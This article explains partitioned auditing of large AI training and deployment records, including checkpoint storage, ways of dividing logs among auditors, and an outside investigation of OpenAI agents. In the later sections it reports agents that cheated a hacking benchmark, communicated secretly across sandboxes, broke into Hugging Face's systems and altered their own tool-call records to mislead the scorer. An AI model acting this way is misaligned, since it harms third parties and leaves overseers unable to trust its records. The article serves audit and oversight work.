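# Partitioned auditing of very large AI training and deployment logs

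## What records does a large AI run leave, and why can one auditor not read them all?

Partitioned auditing means dividing the records of a large AI system among several stores and several reviewers, so that nobody has to read all of them and the developer does not have to trust any one outsider with everything. The phrase is not an established term. The closest concept in the literature is "compartmentalization", which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as structuring an audit so that different auditors learn about and assess different aspects of a company's operations. Compartmentalization covers the whole company, including board minutes and staff interviews, while partitioned auditing mainly concerns the records that software writes while people train, test and run an AI model.

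An auditor here is a person or body outside the developer's chain of command that checks records against a claim or a rule. Suppose a developer claims that before release it tested whether its new model could help with cyberattacks, and that the model stayed below the company's danger threshold. To check this, an auditor has to find out which version the company tested, what happened during the test, and whether customers are now using that version. Those facts are in different records, most of which the developer's own software wrote.

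### The four kinds of record

Training a large language model means adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine its output, also called weights) in many small steps. During training, the software writes a time-ordered record, called the training log, of the step reached, the size of the model's errors, the settings in force and any hardware faults. Companies may also keep records of computing power. Brundage and colleagues include among these records of how processors were allocated to jobs and how declared computing was reconciled with logged computing. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) recommends that the developer also record the source and licence of each part of the training data, and the approval that let the run begin.

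An auditor reads a training log to find out whether the run matched what the developer declared. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Meta's Llama 3, or more than eight a day, of which 419 were unexpected. The log of one long run can therefore contain hundreds of stops and restarts, and the auditor has to distinguish restarts after a processor failure from restarts with undeclared changes to the settings.

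Interruptions are also why developers save checkpoints. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights that training can resume from, usually stored with the state of the optimiser (the procedure that decides how to adjust each weight). In large runs each processor writes its own share, so a checkpoint is a set of many files. An auditor can load successive checkpoints to see when a capability appeared, or compare one with the model on sale to check whether they are the same. However, few checkpoints may survive. In the design that Han and colleagues propose, the training system takes frequent small snapshots in memory and deletes them once a full copy is safe in remote storage, so a later auditor would have only the full copies.

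An evaluation trace records a test. It contains the test's settings, the score, and a transcript, which is the ordered record of one agent run or conversation, including messages, tool calls and, where the developer keeps it, the model's reasoning. The developer or outside evaluator who runs the test produces the trace. The auditor checks whether the test took place as described, whether the score follows from the transcript, and whether the company selected only its best results, for example by running forty tests and showing the best ten. Brundage and colleagues expect that an auditor could catch such cherry-picking by independently repeating a sample of the company's evaluations as part of an audit lasting months.

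Deployment logs record which version of the model answered, what settings it used, which tools it called, and who changed what. The developer writes some of these logs, and the companies that build products on the model write others. Ojewale and colleagues describe an imagined bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards a mortgage that the underwriters later find unsuitable. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version of the model was live in that channel on that day, which prompt templates and generation settings were active, who approved the release, and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix. They report that in many current deployments this information is scattered across experiment trackers, build-system logs, configuration files and email threads.

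Engineers keep much of this material to find bugs rather than to support audits. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, distinguishes ordinary logging from evidence made for an auditor, which should be complete, reveal tampering, and remain usable when the reader has only part of it. Tallam writes about agents at work inside businesses, and argues for these properties without formally proving them. But a divided audit depends on the last property, since each auditor has only part of the evidence.

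### How much there is

Checkpoints are the bulkiest of the four. A common recipe stores each weight twice, once in a compact 16-bit form for computing and once at full precision. The optimiser, usually one called Adam, adds two running averages per weight. Han and colleagues put the total at 14 bytes per parameter. For an illustrative model of one trillion parameters, that gives:

| Saved item | Bytes per parameter | One trillion parameters |
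|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 2 TB |
| Full-precision copy of the weights | 4 | 4 TB |
| Running average of gradients | 4 | 4 TB |
| Running average of squared gradients | 4 | 4 TB |
| Total | 14 | 14 TB |

(A gradient is the direction and amount by which a training step would change a weight.) A thousand such checkpoints come to 14 petabytes. Copying them to an auditor over a dedicated 10-gigabit-per-second line would take about 130 days.

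*LLMTailor* (2026) also reports that a checkpoint is at least seven times the size of the 16-bit model. Some developers store a little less. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), which describes training software for the open Olmo models, reports a measured size of 1,863 GiB, or about 2 TB, for a checkpoint of 166.7 billion parameters. That is 12 bytes per parameter instead of 14, because the software rebuilds the 16-bit weights on loading. The checkpoint is one seventh smaller as a result, which doesn't change the auditor's problem much.

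An auditor loads and runs a checkpoint rather than reading it, so its size is a matter of storage, transfer and computing. Transcripts take up little space, but somebody has to understand them. Suppose an auditor receives 1,300 transcripts of three million tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one), or 3.9 billion tokens in total. At roughly four bytes per token, they take up about 16 gigabytes and fit on a memory stick. A person who reads 330 tokens a minute, or about 250 English words, would need 11.8 million minutes, or some 197,000 hours, to read them. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is close to 100 person-years for reading alone.

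These numbers are illustrative, but a real investigation faced the same difficulty. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, had six days at OpenAI to study how its agents came to attack the company Hugging Face. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), they found manual analysis "completely infeasible" in that time, so an AI model did much of the reading. At the speed assumed above, three people reading eight hours a day for six days would cover 2.9 million tokens, slightly less than one of the 1,300 transcripts.

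### Reasons for dividing the work

The obvious reason one auditor cannot read all the records is their volume. A hundred readers can finish in one year what would take one reader a hundred years, but someone still has to pay for 100 person-years of work. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that an audit lasting several months might cost $1,000,000 or more. A million dollars spread over 100 person-years leaves $10,000 for each reader's annual salary. So adding readers will not be enough, and auditors will also have to sample the records or get help from machines.

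Developers also do not want any outsider to know everything, because the records contain trade secrets and customers' private conversations. AI companies worry that evaluators working inside their offices could take proprietary information to rivals, according to *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report carried in The Straits Times. In the pilot it describes, the two outside researchers worked on OpenAI's own devices, which never left the premises. Brundage and colleagues point out that privacy law limits access to some datasets and that export controls may bar foreign nationals from certain information, so one auditor may be unable to see a record that a colleague can. They borrow from arms control the idea of a transparency-security trade-off, in which the information that would reassure outsiders is often dangerous to share. The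 "low-tech" answers they suggest include background checks and dividing the sensitive material among different auditors.

Access already varies by role, even where nobody planned it. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), external researchers often have to query a deployed system from outside, while a company's internal teams may see the weights and the training pipeline, and no single actor sees everything.

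A burglar or hacker can also steal records from a discreet auditor, and anyone who steals a checkpoint has the model. The 16-bit weights in the table above make up only 2 of the 14 terabytes and would fit on a portable drive. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) applies the principle of least privilege, which gives each person only the access their task requires. Generalist auditors get read-only access to policies, governance documents and finance records. Technical evaluators, who handle the weights and the logs of deliberate attacks on the model, work in clean rooms with no outside network connection and no way to export data. The proposal covers a company's internal auditors, but the same reasoning applies to external ones. Giving ten auditors a tenth of the records each limits what one theft can expose, but it also gives a thief ten places to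 try.

Two auditors can give independent opinions on the same question only if they examine the same evidence, which conflicts with the aim of showing each auditor as little as possible. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. The highest, which they consider infeasible today, calls for several independently selected teams with no shared dependencies, each with full access to the organisation, so the records are not divided among them. A practical scheme probably has to combine the two approaches by giving each record to one auditor in most cases and to several in a chosen few.

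Having more auditors does not necessarily mean having more independent opinions. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) considers AI agents that check other AI agents, and counts two agents on the same underlying model as "one opinion, not two". In the paper's mathematical model, which is not a field test, an internal audit that relies on the audited system's model family and on the provider's own logs finds nothing in the worst case. The concern about logs holds even without this result, because if five firms all work from one set of records supplied by the developer, any gap in those records affects all five.

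### Integrity, completeness and coverage

Suppose several auditors divide the records among themselves and all report that nothing is wrong. How strongly their reports support that conclusion depends on three properties that are easy to confuse. Integrity means that nobody has changed a record since the system wrote it. Completeness means that every record relevant to the audit question exists and the auditors can access it. Coverage is the share of the relevant records that the auditors have examined.

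A log can have integrity and full audit coverage but still be incomplete, even if no one has cheated. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) measured how many records are lost without warning when several processes write to the same log at once. The loss was 9.66% with two writers and 31.32% with eight. If two processes recorded an agent's 1,000 tool calls in a day and lost records at the same rate, about 97 calls would be missing from the log. Auditors could confirm that the remaining 903 records were unaltered, read every one, and truthfully report full integrity and 100% coverage of the log, but they would not find a dangerous action in one of the missing calls.

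If all 1,000 records had survived unaltered and the auditors had read 50, the log would have integrity and completeness but only 5% coverage. If an employee had rewritten one record before the auditors read all 1,000, the log would be complete and fully covered but would lack integrity.

Of the three, completeness is the hardest to establish. Engineers have well-known ways to make later changes to a log detectable, and auditors can measure coverage by counting, provided that they know the true total. But the 903 surviving records contain no trace of the other 97. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem, and they apply it not only to lines lost from a log but also to whole training runs that a company never disclosed. Dividing the records makes this problem worse in one respect. Each auditor may find no gaps in their part while a record that went to none of them is missing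 from the audit, and no single auditor has a reason to look for it.

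## How are the records divided among stores and auditors?

The records of a large AI run are split up long before an auditor asks for them. Engineers divide checkpoints to save them faster, and business arrangements leave many logs with other companies. An auditor can only receive records that some store still holds and that somebody can reassemble.

### Where the records are

Checkpoints come in many files because a large model does not fit on one processor. Older training software usually wrote a whole model to a single file. According to *DataStates-LLM* (2024), a paper on saving checkpoints faster, software now splits the model by layer and by worker (one of the processes that train it in parallel) and writes each piece to its own file. Gossman, Maurya and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns* that this produces hundreds to thousands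 of files per checkpoint, each from a few megabytes to several gigabytes.

A single checkpoint can contain even more files. Wan, Han and colleagues (2024), in *ByteCheckpoint*, describe the system that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, built for its own training runs. Every worker writes three files, one each for the weights, the optimiser and extras such as the state of the random-number generator. They used the system to train a model of 405 billion parameters on 8,960 processors. With one worker per processor, each checkpoint has 26,880 files, not counting those that record how far each worker has read into the training data.

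ByteDance's engineers also choose a storage system for each job, from local disks for debugging to shared file systems for formal training. On the shared system, the company moves older checkpoints from fast drives to slower ones but keeps them all "for traceability". That helps an auditor who examines them a year later, but the policy doesn't cover checkpoints on local disks.

Where deployment logs are stored depends more on sales arrangements than on engineering. A developer might store European customers' conversations in Europe, log its chatbot and its programming assistant in separate databases, and promise one large customer to store nothing. A cloud company that resells the model may hold logs that the developer never sees. Each store also has its own deletion schedule. If a developer keeps conversations for 30 days, security alerts for a year and billing records for seven years, an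 auditor investigating a March incident in June will find the alert and the bill but not the conversation.

Outside evaluators and contractors hold records too. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models reached the internet from, or while interacting with, a third party's test environment and broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had the transcripts. The operator of the environment would normally have the network logs, and each victim would have its own server logs. A full account of one break-in could therefore require records from three parties.

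### Putting a checkpoint or a run back together

To use a checkpoint, an auditor needs its index as well as its files. In ByteDance's system, one index file covers the whole checkpoint. For each piece of every tensor (a block of numbers, such as the weights of one layer), the index lists the piece's position in the complete tensor, the file that contains it, and its starting point and length in that file. Without the index, an auditor with all 26,880 files would have no easy way to put the terabytes of numbers in order.

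For the same reason, auditors who want to run a model cannot divide a checkpoint's files among themselves. An auditor with a tenth of the files has no working model, so someone has to reassemble the files before any test.

The index also lets auditors test the model on smaller machines, so they do not need 8,960 processors. If eight workers saved a checkpoint and only four are available to load it, the software looks up which bytes each of the four needs. Such rearrangements are routine. Wan and colleagues counted 19,844 of them in six months for evaluation jobs alone.

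PyTorch's *Distributed Checkpoint* (2022) documents a common tool for saving and loading models. Each checkpoint has an identifier, which may be a folder name or a database key depending on the storage, and the software must read the index stored under it before loading any weights. PyTorch does not guarantee that one version can read what another version saved, so an auditor who opens a three-year-old checkpoint may need the PyTorch version that saved it.

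The records of an agent's run are divided differently. The transcript may be in one database, the activity of the agent's tools in another and the network traffic in a third. To match them, an auditor needs a run identifier that every system writes with each entry. Wijk and colleagues, who investigated the attack on Hugging Face, had about 1,300 transcripts and a separate dataset of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted to an unsanctioned message board. The word "PHASEONE" appeared in both, and the investigators thought it was a phase of some project until they learned on their third visit to OpenAI that it was an agent's name.

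Clocks matter because auditors often need to know who acted first. The transcripts' times were all in UTC, but the investigators reconstructed the times in their charts of board activity and warn of small errors. An error of even a few seconds can reverse the apparent order of events. Suppose agent A sends a message at 14:00:00 and agent B reads it at 14:00:02, but A's clock is three seconds fast. The logs will show B reading the message one second before A sent it.

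### Nine ways to assign the records

Once the records are usable, someone has to decide which auditor gets which. The common options differ in which records they keep together and in who decides how to divide them.

| Records divided by | Stay together | Separated | Who sets the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Events of the same days | Slow changes, and events that run past the boundary | Whoever picks the dates |
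| Training segment | Data, settings and weights between two checkpoints | Gradual changes over the whole training run | The developer, through its saving schedule |
| Model | One model's tests and use | Comparisons between models, and joint work by several | The developer, which decides what counts as a new model |
| Company | One developer's records | Users and attacks that move between companies | Contracts or regulators |
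| User account | One account's activity | People with several accounts, and customers who act together | The customer, who opens the accounts |
| Risk domain | Evidence on one danger, such as cyberattacks | Cases that belong to two domains or to none | Whoever sorts the records |
| Sensitivity | Records of similar secrecy | Open and secret evidence about the same event | Mostly the developer, within privacy and export law |
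| Keyword search | Records with the chosen words | The same conduct in other words | Whoever picks the words |
| Chance | A cross-section of everything | Records that belong together | Nobody, if the draw is fair |

As an example, Ana, Ben and Chloe have to audit a company's 12,000 agent transcripts from February, 3,000 for each week. The three auditors do not talk to one another while they read. They want to know whether the agents' failure rate rose during the month, whether any one customer misused the system, and whether agents that should have worked alone communicated with each other.

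Suppose the true answer is yes in all three cases. Agents failed at 2% of their tasks in the first two weeks and at 5% in the last two. One customer obtained an attack tool by asking for harmless-looking pieces of it throughout the month. And two agents working for different customers exchanged messages through a shared folder. What a single auditor can find out depends on the division:

| Division | Did the failure rate rise? | Did one customer misuse the system? | Did agents communicate? |
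|---|---|---|---|
| By week | Not if the rise falls on a boundary | Only if enough of the misuse falls in one auditor's weeks | Yes, unless the exchange crosses a boundary |
| By customer | Yes, among that auditor's customers | Yes, if the customer uses one account | Only if the same auditor has both customers |
| At random | Yes | Only if a few transcripts are enough to reveal it | Often not |

### By week

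Three auditors divide February's records by week. Ana takes the first week, Ben the second, and Chloe the last two. Ana and Ben each find a steady failure rate of 2%, and Chloe finds a steady 5%, so none of them sees a rise. They could detect it by comparing their three rates, provided they had agreed beforehand on what counts as a failure.

The misuse is harder to detect because it can't be summarized in a single number. Ana and Ben each have about a quarter of the customer's requests, Chloe has half, and each set may look like ordinary programming work.

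The agents' transcripts include tool calls and, according to AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, the outputs that the tools return. A message passed through a shared folder therefore appears as a tool call in the sender's transcript and as a tool output in the reader's. If both agents ran in the second week, Ben has both records. If one left its message on the last evening of that week and the other read it the next morning, Ben has the sender's record and Chloe has the reader's, so neither can confirm the exchange alone.

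Dividing records by time is easy because nobody has to understand a record to read its date. But whoever picks the dates can also decide what the auditors never see. OpenAI set the dates for Wijk and colleagues at 26 June to 13 July 2026, and earlier training incidents at the company were out of scope. Dividing a training log by segment can also keep auditors from seeing important changes, because a model may change little between successive checkpoints but a great deal over a hundred.

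### By customer

Now each auditor takes a third of the customers for the whole month. If Ben is the auditor assigned the misusing customer, he has all of that customer's requests and can see what they add up to. The customer can defeat this by opening three accounts, because the company sorts by account and may not know that one person is behind all three.

Each auditor can also follow the failure rate over the full four weeks. If a fault in the model caused the rise, all three auditors are likely to notice it. If one customer's difficult new task caused it, only one auditor will see it, and the other two will truthfully report no change.

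Auditors probably won't be able to confirm the exchange between the agents, because the agents worked for different customers. Any division of records that follows the boundaries a developer uses to keep its agents apart has this weakness. It assumes that those boundaries work, which is one of the things the auditors want to check. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI ran about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) to isolate them, but they still found a way to communicate. Assigning each sandbox to a different auditor would have hidden most of what the agents did together.

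Dividing the records by model would have had a similar effect there, because OpenAI's experiments ran tens of thousands of agents on several models at once. Dividing them by company would have put the agents' transcripts with one auditor and Hugging Face's server logs with another. But a division by company would reduce the risk of leaks to rivals, a concern Brundage and colleagues raise about companies sharing auditors.

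### At random

If a computer assigns each transcript to an auditor at random, every auditor receives about 1,000 from each week. Each should find around 20 failures a week at first and around 50 later, so all three can see the rise and check their estimates against one another's. This is the best of the three divisions for questions about rates.

This way of dividing the records works poorly for studying anything that spans several transcripts. Both sides of the agents' exchange go to the same auditor only one time in three, and the misusing customer's requests are split among three auditors. Any of the auditors would notice a customer who asked for the whole attack tool in one request, but would probably miss one who asked for it in pieces.

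The company could randomly assign customers, rather than individual transcripts, to the three parts. This would keep each customer's transcripts for the month together without letting anyone choose where they go, although a few very large customers would make the parts less alike.

A random draw also protects against a developer steering awkward records away from a capable auditor, but only if the auditors control the draw. A developer that runs the draw in private can repeat it until it likes the result. Brundage and colleagues list random sampling of logs among the safeguards against selective disclosure. Even a fair draw can't select records that the developer leaves off the list it supplies.

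Auditors can recover some of the lost connections if each of them also receives one undivided record. Wijk and colleagues drew 30 runs at random and found that nine of the agents had at some point received assignments that originated with a single coordinating agent, sometimes indirectly through other agents. They could trace this because they also had the message board. If Ana, Ben and Chloe each had the full log of the shared folder along with a random third of the transcripts, any of them could find the messages and then ask for the two transcripts involved.

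### By content

Sorting records by date or account doesn't require understanding them, but sorting by risk, secrecy or wording requires a judgement about each record before the audit has properly begun. A wrong judgement can keep a record from the auditor who needs it.

Anthropic selected records by risk when it reviewed its cybersecurity tests. The review covered 141,006 evaluation runs, which Fortune (2026) describes as individual test sessions in a controlled environment. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, these were the runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, and six of them were affected. Even within that set, an auditor who drew 1,000 runs at random would have had only about a 4% chance of drawing any of the six. The criterion was sensible because it depended on how the test was set up, not on a guess about what the model had done. Still, the review would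 have missed any affected run that Anthropic had wrongly classed as having no route to the internet.

Keyword searches fail more easily because the searcher has to know the vocabulary in advance. The agents in the Hugging Face incident called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen the reverse-engineered answer to its task. Someone who searched only for "cheating" would have missed every message that used "poisoned" instead. An auditor can improve the search terms after reading some of the records, but by then someone has already chosen which records to hand over.

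*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* sorts a company's information by sensitivity into four kinds: structural (such as organisation charts and safety policies), procedural (internal reports and system documentation), operational (incident records and staff interviews) and technical (evaluations, logs and code). Withholding the technical records from most of the auditors limits an audit more for some questions than for others.

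Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured something close to this in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much access the network had to a model's internals, how many queries it could make, and how large the network was. More queries and a larger network helped more than access to the internals in estimating whether a classifier treated two groups differently. Access to the internals was decisive, however, in detecting a developer who passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another.

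This suggests that an auditor who counts outcomes loses little if another team keeps the model's internals, while an auditor who checks whether the reported outputs are genuine may lose the best evidence. These two tests used small classifiers, and the experiment varied queries rather than access to logs, so the results are only indirect evidence about dividing the records of a large system.

### Dividing the subject matter

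Brundage and colleagues list compartmentalization alongside "clean teams", people who may see secrets but take no part in decisions where the secrets would create a conflict of interest. Compartmentalization covers both who learns about what, which depends on how the records are divided, and who assesses what, which depends on how the subject is divided, but an audit can make these two divisions separately.

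So far Ana, Ben and Chloe have each taken a share of the records and asked all three questions about it. They could instead divide the questions, with all three reading all 12,000 transcripts but Ana looking only for failures, Ben for misuse and Chloe for communication. This would allow them to answer all three questions, and it helps when the auditors have different expertise. But it triples the reading and doesn't protect confidentiality, because every auditor sees every customer's data.

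*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* divides auditing into three levels. Model-level audits examine dangerous capabilities and safeguards such as refusals, system-level audits examine access controls and monitoring, and governance-level audits examine who may approve or stop a release. Conclusions about the model go out of date fastest because people keep finding new ways around its safeguards, while governance arrangements change less often. Auditors assigned to different levels may therefore have to repeat their work on very different schedules.

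The subject is easier to divide than the records, because one record can bear on several parts of the subject. A transcript of an agent escaping its sandbox is relevant to the model (it tried to escape), the system (the sandbox failed) and governance (the escape should have been reported). If only one specialist receives the transcript, the other two lose evidence they need, so dividing the subject usually means giving some records to several specialists.

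It also leaves no auditor responsible for the connections between the subjects. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, screened 4,259 documents for AI audits that examine how components work together, and found 58. Nearly two-thirds of those proposed an approach rather than applying an existing one. In aerospace, by contrast, such audits are mandatory, and engineers test the whole system for system-level faults.

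The Hugging Face incident shows how a fault can lie between components. The agents communicated by creating folders in the cache of a repository from which they installed software. This required only the minimal permissions for installing packages, and as Wijk and colleagues understand it, the repository's makers had not designed it to keep users from communicating. Separate auditors of the repository and the permissions could therefore each have found nothing wrong. The mistake was letting agents that had to be kept apart write to the same repository. To find it, at least one auditor would have needed to be assigned the connections between components and given the records from both sides.

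## What happened when outside investigators received only part of the logs?

OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues the records of the attack on Hugging Face in instalments, and the investigators documented how each one changed their understanding. They also measured how much they were missing, which makes their investigation an unusually clear example of an audit that began with a fraction of the evidence.

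### The attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, to test the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model trained to be highly persistent. In each exercise an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Some exercises may be impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from that group. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flag for any task without doing the exercise, but they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for it. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The investigators think the agents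 mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran commands inside the company's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't connect it with its own agents until 20 July.

### The terms of access

On 29 July OpenAI reached an agreement with METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that work on AI safety. METR sent Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Redwood sent Ryan Greenblatt. They expected to spend two days at OpenAI, from the evening of 29 July to 31 July, but OpenAI invited them back for 5–6 August and again for 15–16 August. They took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

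The agreement limited them to seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them internally or only for testing?
2. What prompts and instructions did the agents have?
3. What were the agents' key actions, and in what order?
4. How did the agents reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal what they did?
6. Did they collaborate significantly, and how?
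7. Did the nature of ExploitGym contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the question about ExploitGym. The other six resemble questions METR had proposed in an earlier post about how to investigate such incidents. That post also covered three topics the agreement left out: whether an incident belongs to a wider pattern, whether the agents would do something worse in other circumstances, and how training produced the behaviour. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, and the company's own investigation and planned repairs.

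The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They asked for datasets, and OpenAI decided what to collect. They also questioned nine of its researchers in some depth. They could not run the research model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

The outside investigators could study the logs only in OpenAI's offices, according to The Indian Express. This made writing harder because they did much of it elsewhere, where they could not check the logs. For example, after leaving the offices, they added an account of agents pressing another agent to sacrifice its own task for an experiment, but they could not confirm that the agent did so.

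OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report included more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public report, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. Where OpenAI removed something, the two sides worked on wording to describe the omission. On the first page, the investigators state that, in their judgement, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where the text notes it. Readers can't check this, but three named people who saw both versions vouch for it.

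### How the records arrived

| Visit (2026) | Transcripts | Message-board entries | State of the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | About 150,000, then 1.2 million | No confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | Clearer view of the agents' ethical reasoning, but not of how sophisticated their coordination was |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | Large joint projects reconstructed, and altered records discovered |

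When the investigators arrived, OpenAI gave them about 80 selected transcripts and a reconstruction of part of the message board. They asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts and a copy of the whole board. The copy came late on the last day, leaving almost no time to use it. In their first draft, they wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how OpenAI had put the datasets together or what was missing.

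To share a file, an agent had to split it into hundreds or thousands of fragments and post each one separately, so many of the board's 1.2 million entries were only parts of files. After grouping the fragments, the investigators counted about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. Counting each entry as a message or file would have overestimated the total about seventeenfold.

On 3 August the investigators sent OpenAI a list of the records they would need to be more certain they had seen everything relevant. They also offered to continue with what they had, as long as they could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted, saying it would need substantial additional time to assemble the full set.

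During the second visit, the investigators learned how OpenAI had chosen the 285 transcripts. It had searched for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web domain, the vulnerabilities used, and the message board. This method favours agents that took part in the break-in over agents that did the planning and research behind it. The investigators used the transcripts to estimate when the agents acted and to match messages with the agents that wrote and read them. They found that most of the agents that had written messages were missing from the set, and reported this on 7 August. Five days later, OpenAI confirmed the finding with a larger test and invited the investigators back.

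For the third visit OpenAI used a much simpler rule. It searched the ExploitGym transcripts of both models from 7 to 13 July for the board's location followed by "zz", the letters agents put at the start of their messages. This produced 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. The earlier selection had also used mentions of the board as one of its signs, so it presumably drew on fewer runs or applied stricter conditions. The investigators could not have used the list of search terms alone to work out how much the earlier selection left out.

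With nearly all the authors and readers available, the investigators could follow a project from one agent to the next. They found that dozens or hundreds of agents had worked together on general ways to cheat, and that some had risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. They also discovered that agents had altered parts of their own transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed. Cotra told The Indian Express that the team learned about the agents' complex organisation only on its last day at OpenAI. If the work had ended on 31 July as planned, the published report would probably have contained little about these findings.

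### How much was missing

The investigators used the message board to test whether the set of transcripts was complete. An agent had to write each message, so a complete set would contain that agent's transcript. They used cross-tracing, sampling entries from one record and looking for their counterparts in another. They drew 100 messages at random, leaving out files, and judged that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face. They could trace only three of the 15 to an author in the 285 transcripts. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and found six.

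Fifteen messages are too few for a precise estimate, since finding three in 15 is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 4% to 48%. OpenAI repeated the test with 2,000 random messages, narrowed them to around 300 that very clearly concerned the attack, and traced 25% of these. Because a search can miss an author whose transcript is in the set, OpenAI estimated that the investigators had transcripts of roughly 30% of the agent activity during their second visit.

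They repeated the test on the final set with another 100 random messages, all from 7 to 13 July. An AI agent searched the transcripts and found the exact action that wrote 93 of them. Wijk and colleagues believe that it found the responsible agent, though not the action, for six more, and it found no author for one. (Their detailed breakdown lists seven messages in the middle group instead of six and so adds up to 101, but this hardly affects the result.)

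The messages without a matching action help explain what was wrong with the transcripts. Three were sent between half an hour and three and a half hours after the sending agent's transcript ended, which suggests that some transcripts stop too early. Two came from an agent whose sandbox container had been reset, which erased the latest part of its transcript and its memory of that part. This agent later noted in its reasoning that it was seeing messages it had written but did not remember sending.

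The investigators concluded from the test that the agents whose transcripts they held were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but that those transcripts captured only a bit over 90% of it. Quoting only the higher figure would ignore the gaps inside the transcripts. The claim of "well over 95%" is also slightly stronger than the sample alone supports, because 99 successes in 100 are compatible with a true share slightly below 95%.

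As a separate check, the investigators estimated that resets had erased 3–4% of what these agents did after finding the board. They first calculated 7.5%, then lowered the figure for reasons that OpenAI redacted. The lower figure fits the tracing results, but an outside reader can't repeat the adjustment.

### What a search for one board's users cannot find

All these percentages describe activity on the main message board, not the whole attack. OpenAI found the final transcripts by searching for mentions of the board, and the investigators checked them against messages from the same board. If 100 more agents had attacked Hugging Face after exchanging files on another website, without ever mentioning the board, the search would have missed their transcripts. The sampled messages wouldn't have included any from those agents, so the check would have given the same result.

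Agents also communicated outside the main board. Another board, in a different part of the same software repository, was active five hours before the main one. Agents also passed information through other parts of the repository, an outside file-sharing service and datasets on Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that the main board captured at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication within the repository. The investigators consider this estimate consistent with what they saw, but they did not examine it carefully. They give no percentage for channels outside the repository. Their scans suggested that these channels carried a small minority of the communication, but most of the transcripts they scanned came from agents that used the main board.

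The board search returned 1,196 transcripts, and the investigators had about 1,300 altogether. The search therefore left out roughly 100 of the 285 transcripts that OpenAI had chosen for signs of intrusion. Some of these may have fallen outside the search's dates or come from another test, while others may have contained signs of the break-in but no mention of the board. Keeping both sets was sensible because each could include agents that the other missed.

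The search also covered only two models and one set of exercises. The tracing test offers some reassurance, because if agents from other experiments had posted often on the main board, more than one message in 100 should have been impossible to trace to its author. But the test can't detect an agent that attacked without posting.

### Altered records

In at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, agents altered the records of tool calls to show a false action or result, with the aim of misleading the scorer. In the cases the investigators saw, no agent's reasoning stated an aim of misleading a human. All the alterations they found were small and obvious tests. The count is probably too low, because the AI classifier that produced it missed at least one case they knew about, and better alterations would be harder to notice. However, the investigators argue that if agents had gone on to make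 large, undetectable changes, some attempts of middling skill should have turned up, and none did.

OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. However, the transcripts it gave to Wijk and colleagues contained the altered results. Both can be true if the graders and monitors use a different log, which an auditor should then also request. If they use the same transcripts, OpenAI's statement is too strong. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before it was published, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

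The investigators were less sure about the integrity of the message board. OpenAI copied it on 20 July. By then, agents had administrator rights over the computers that ran the repository and could probably have edited or deleted messages. The investigators found agents that tried to do this but none that succeeded. However, they had no transcripts from 19 July, when the agents had the most power to change the record.

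### The AI readers

The investigators used AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol to go through the transcripts, with an estimated $400,000 of free credits. OpenAI raised their rate limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third. At that rate, the model could process 1,300 transcripts of three million tokens each in about ten minutes.

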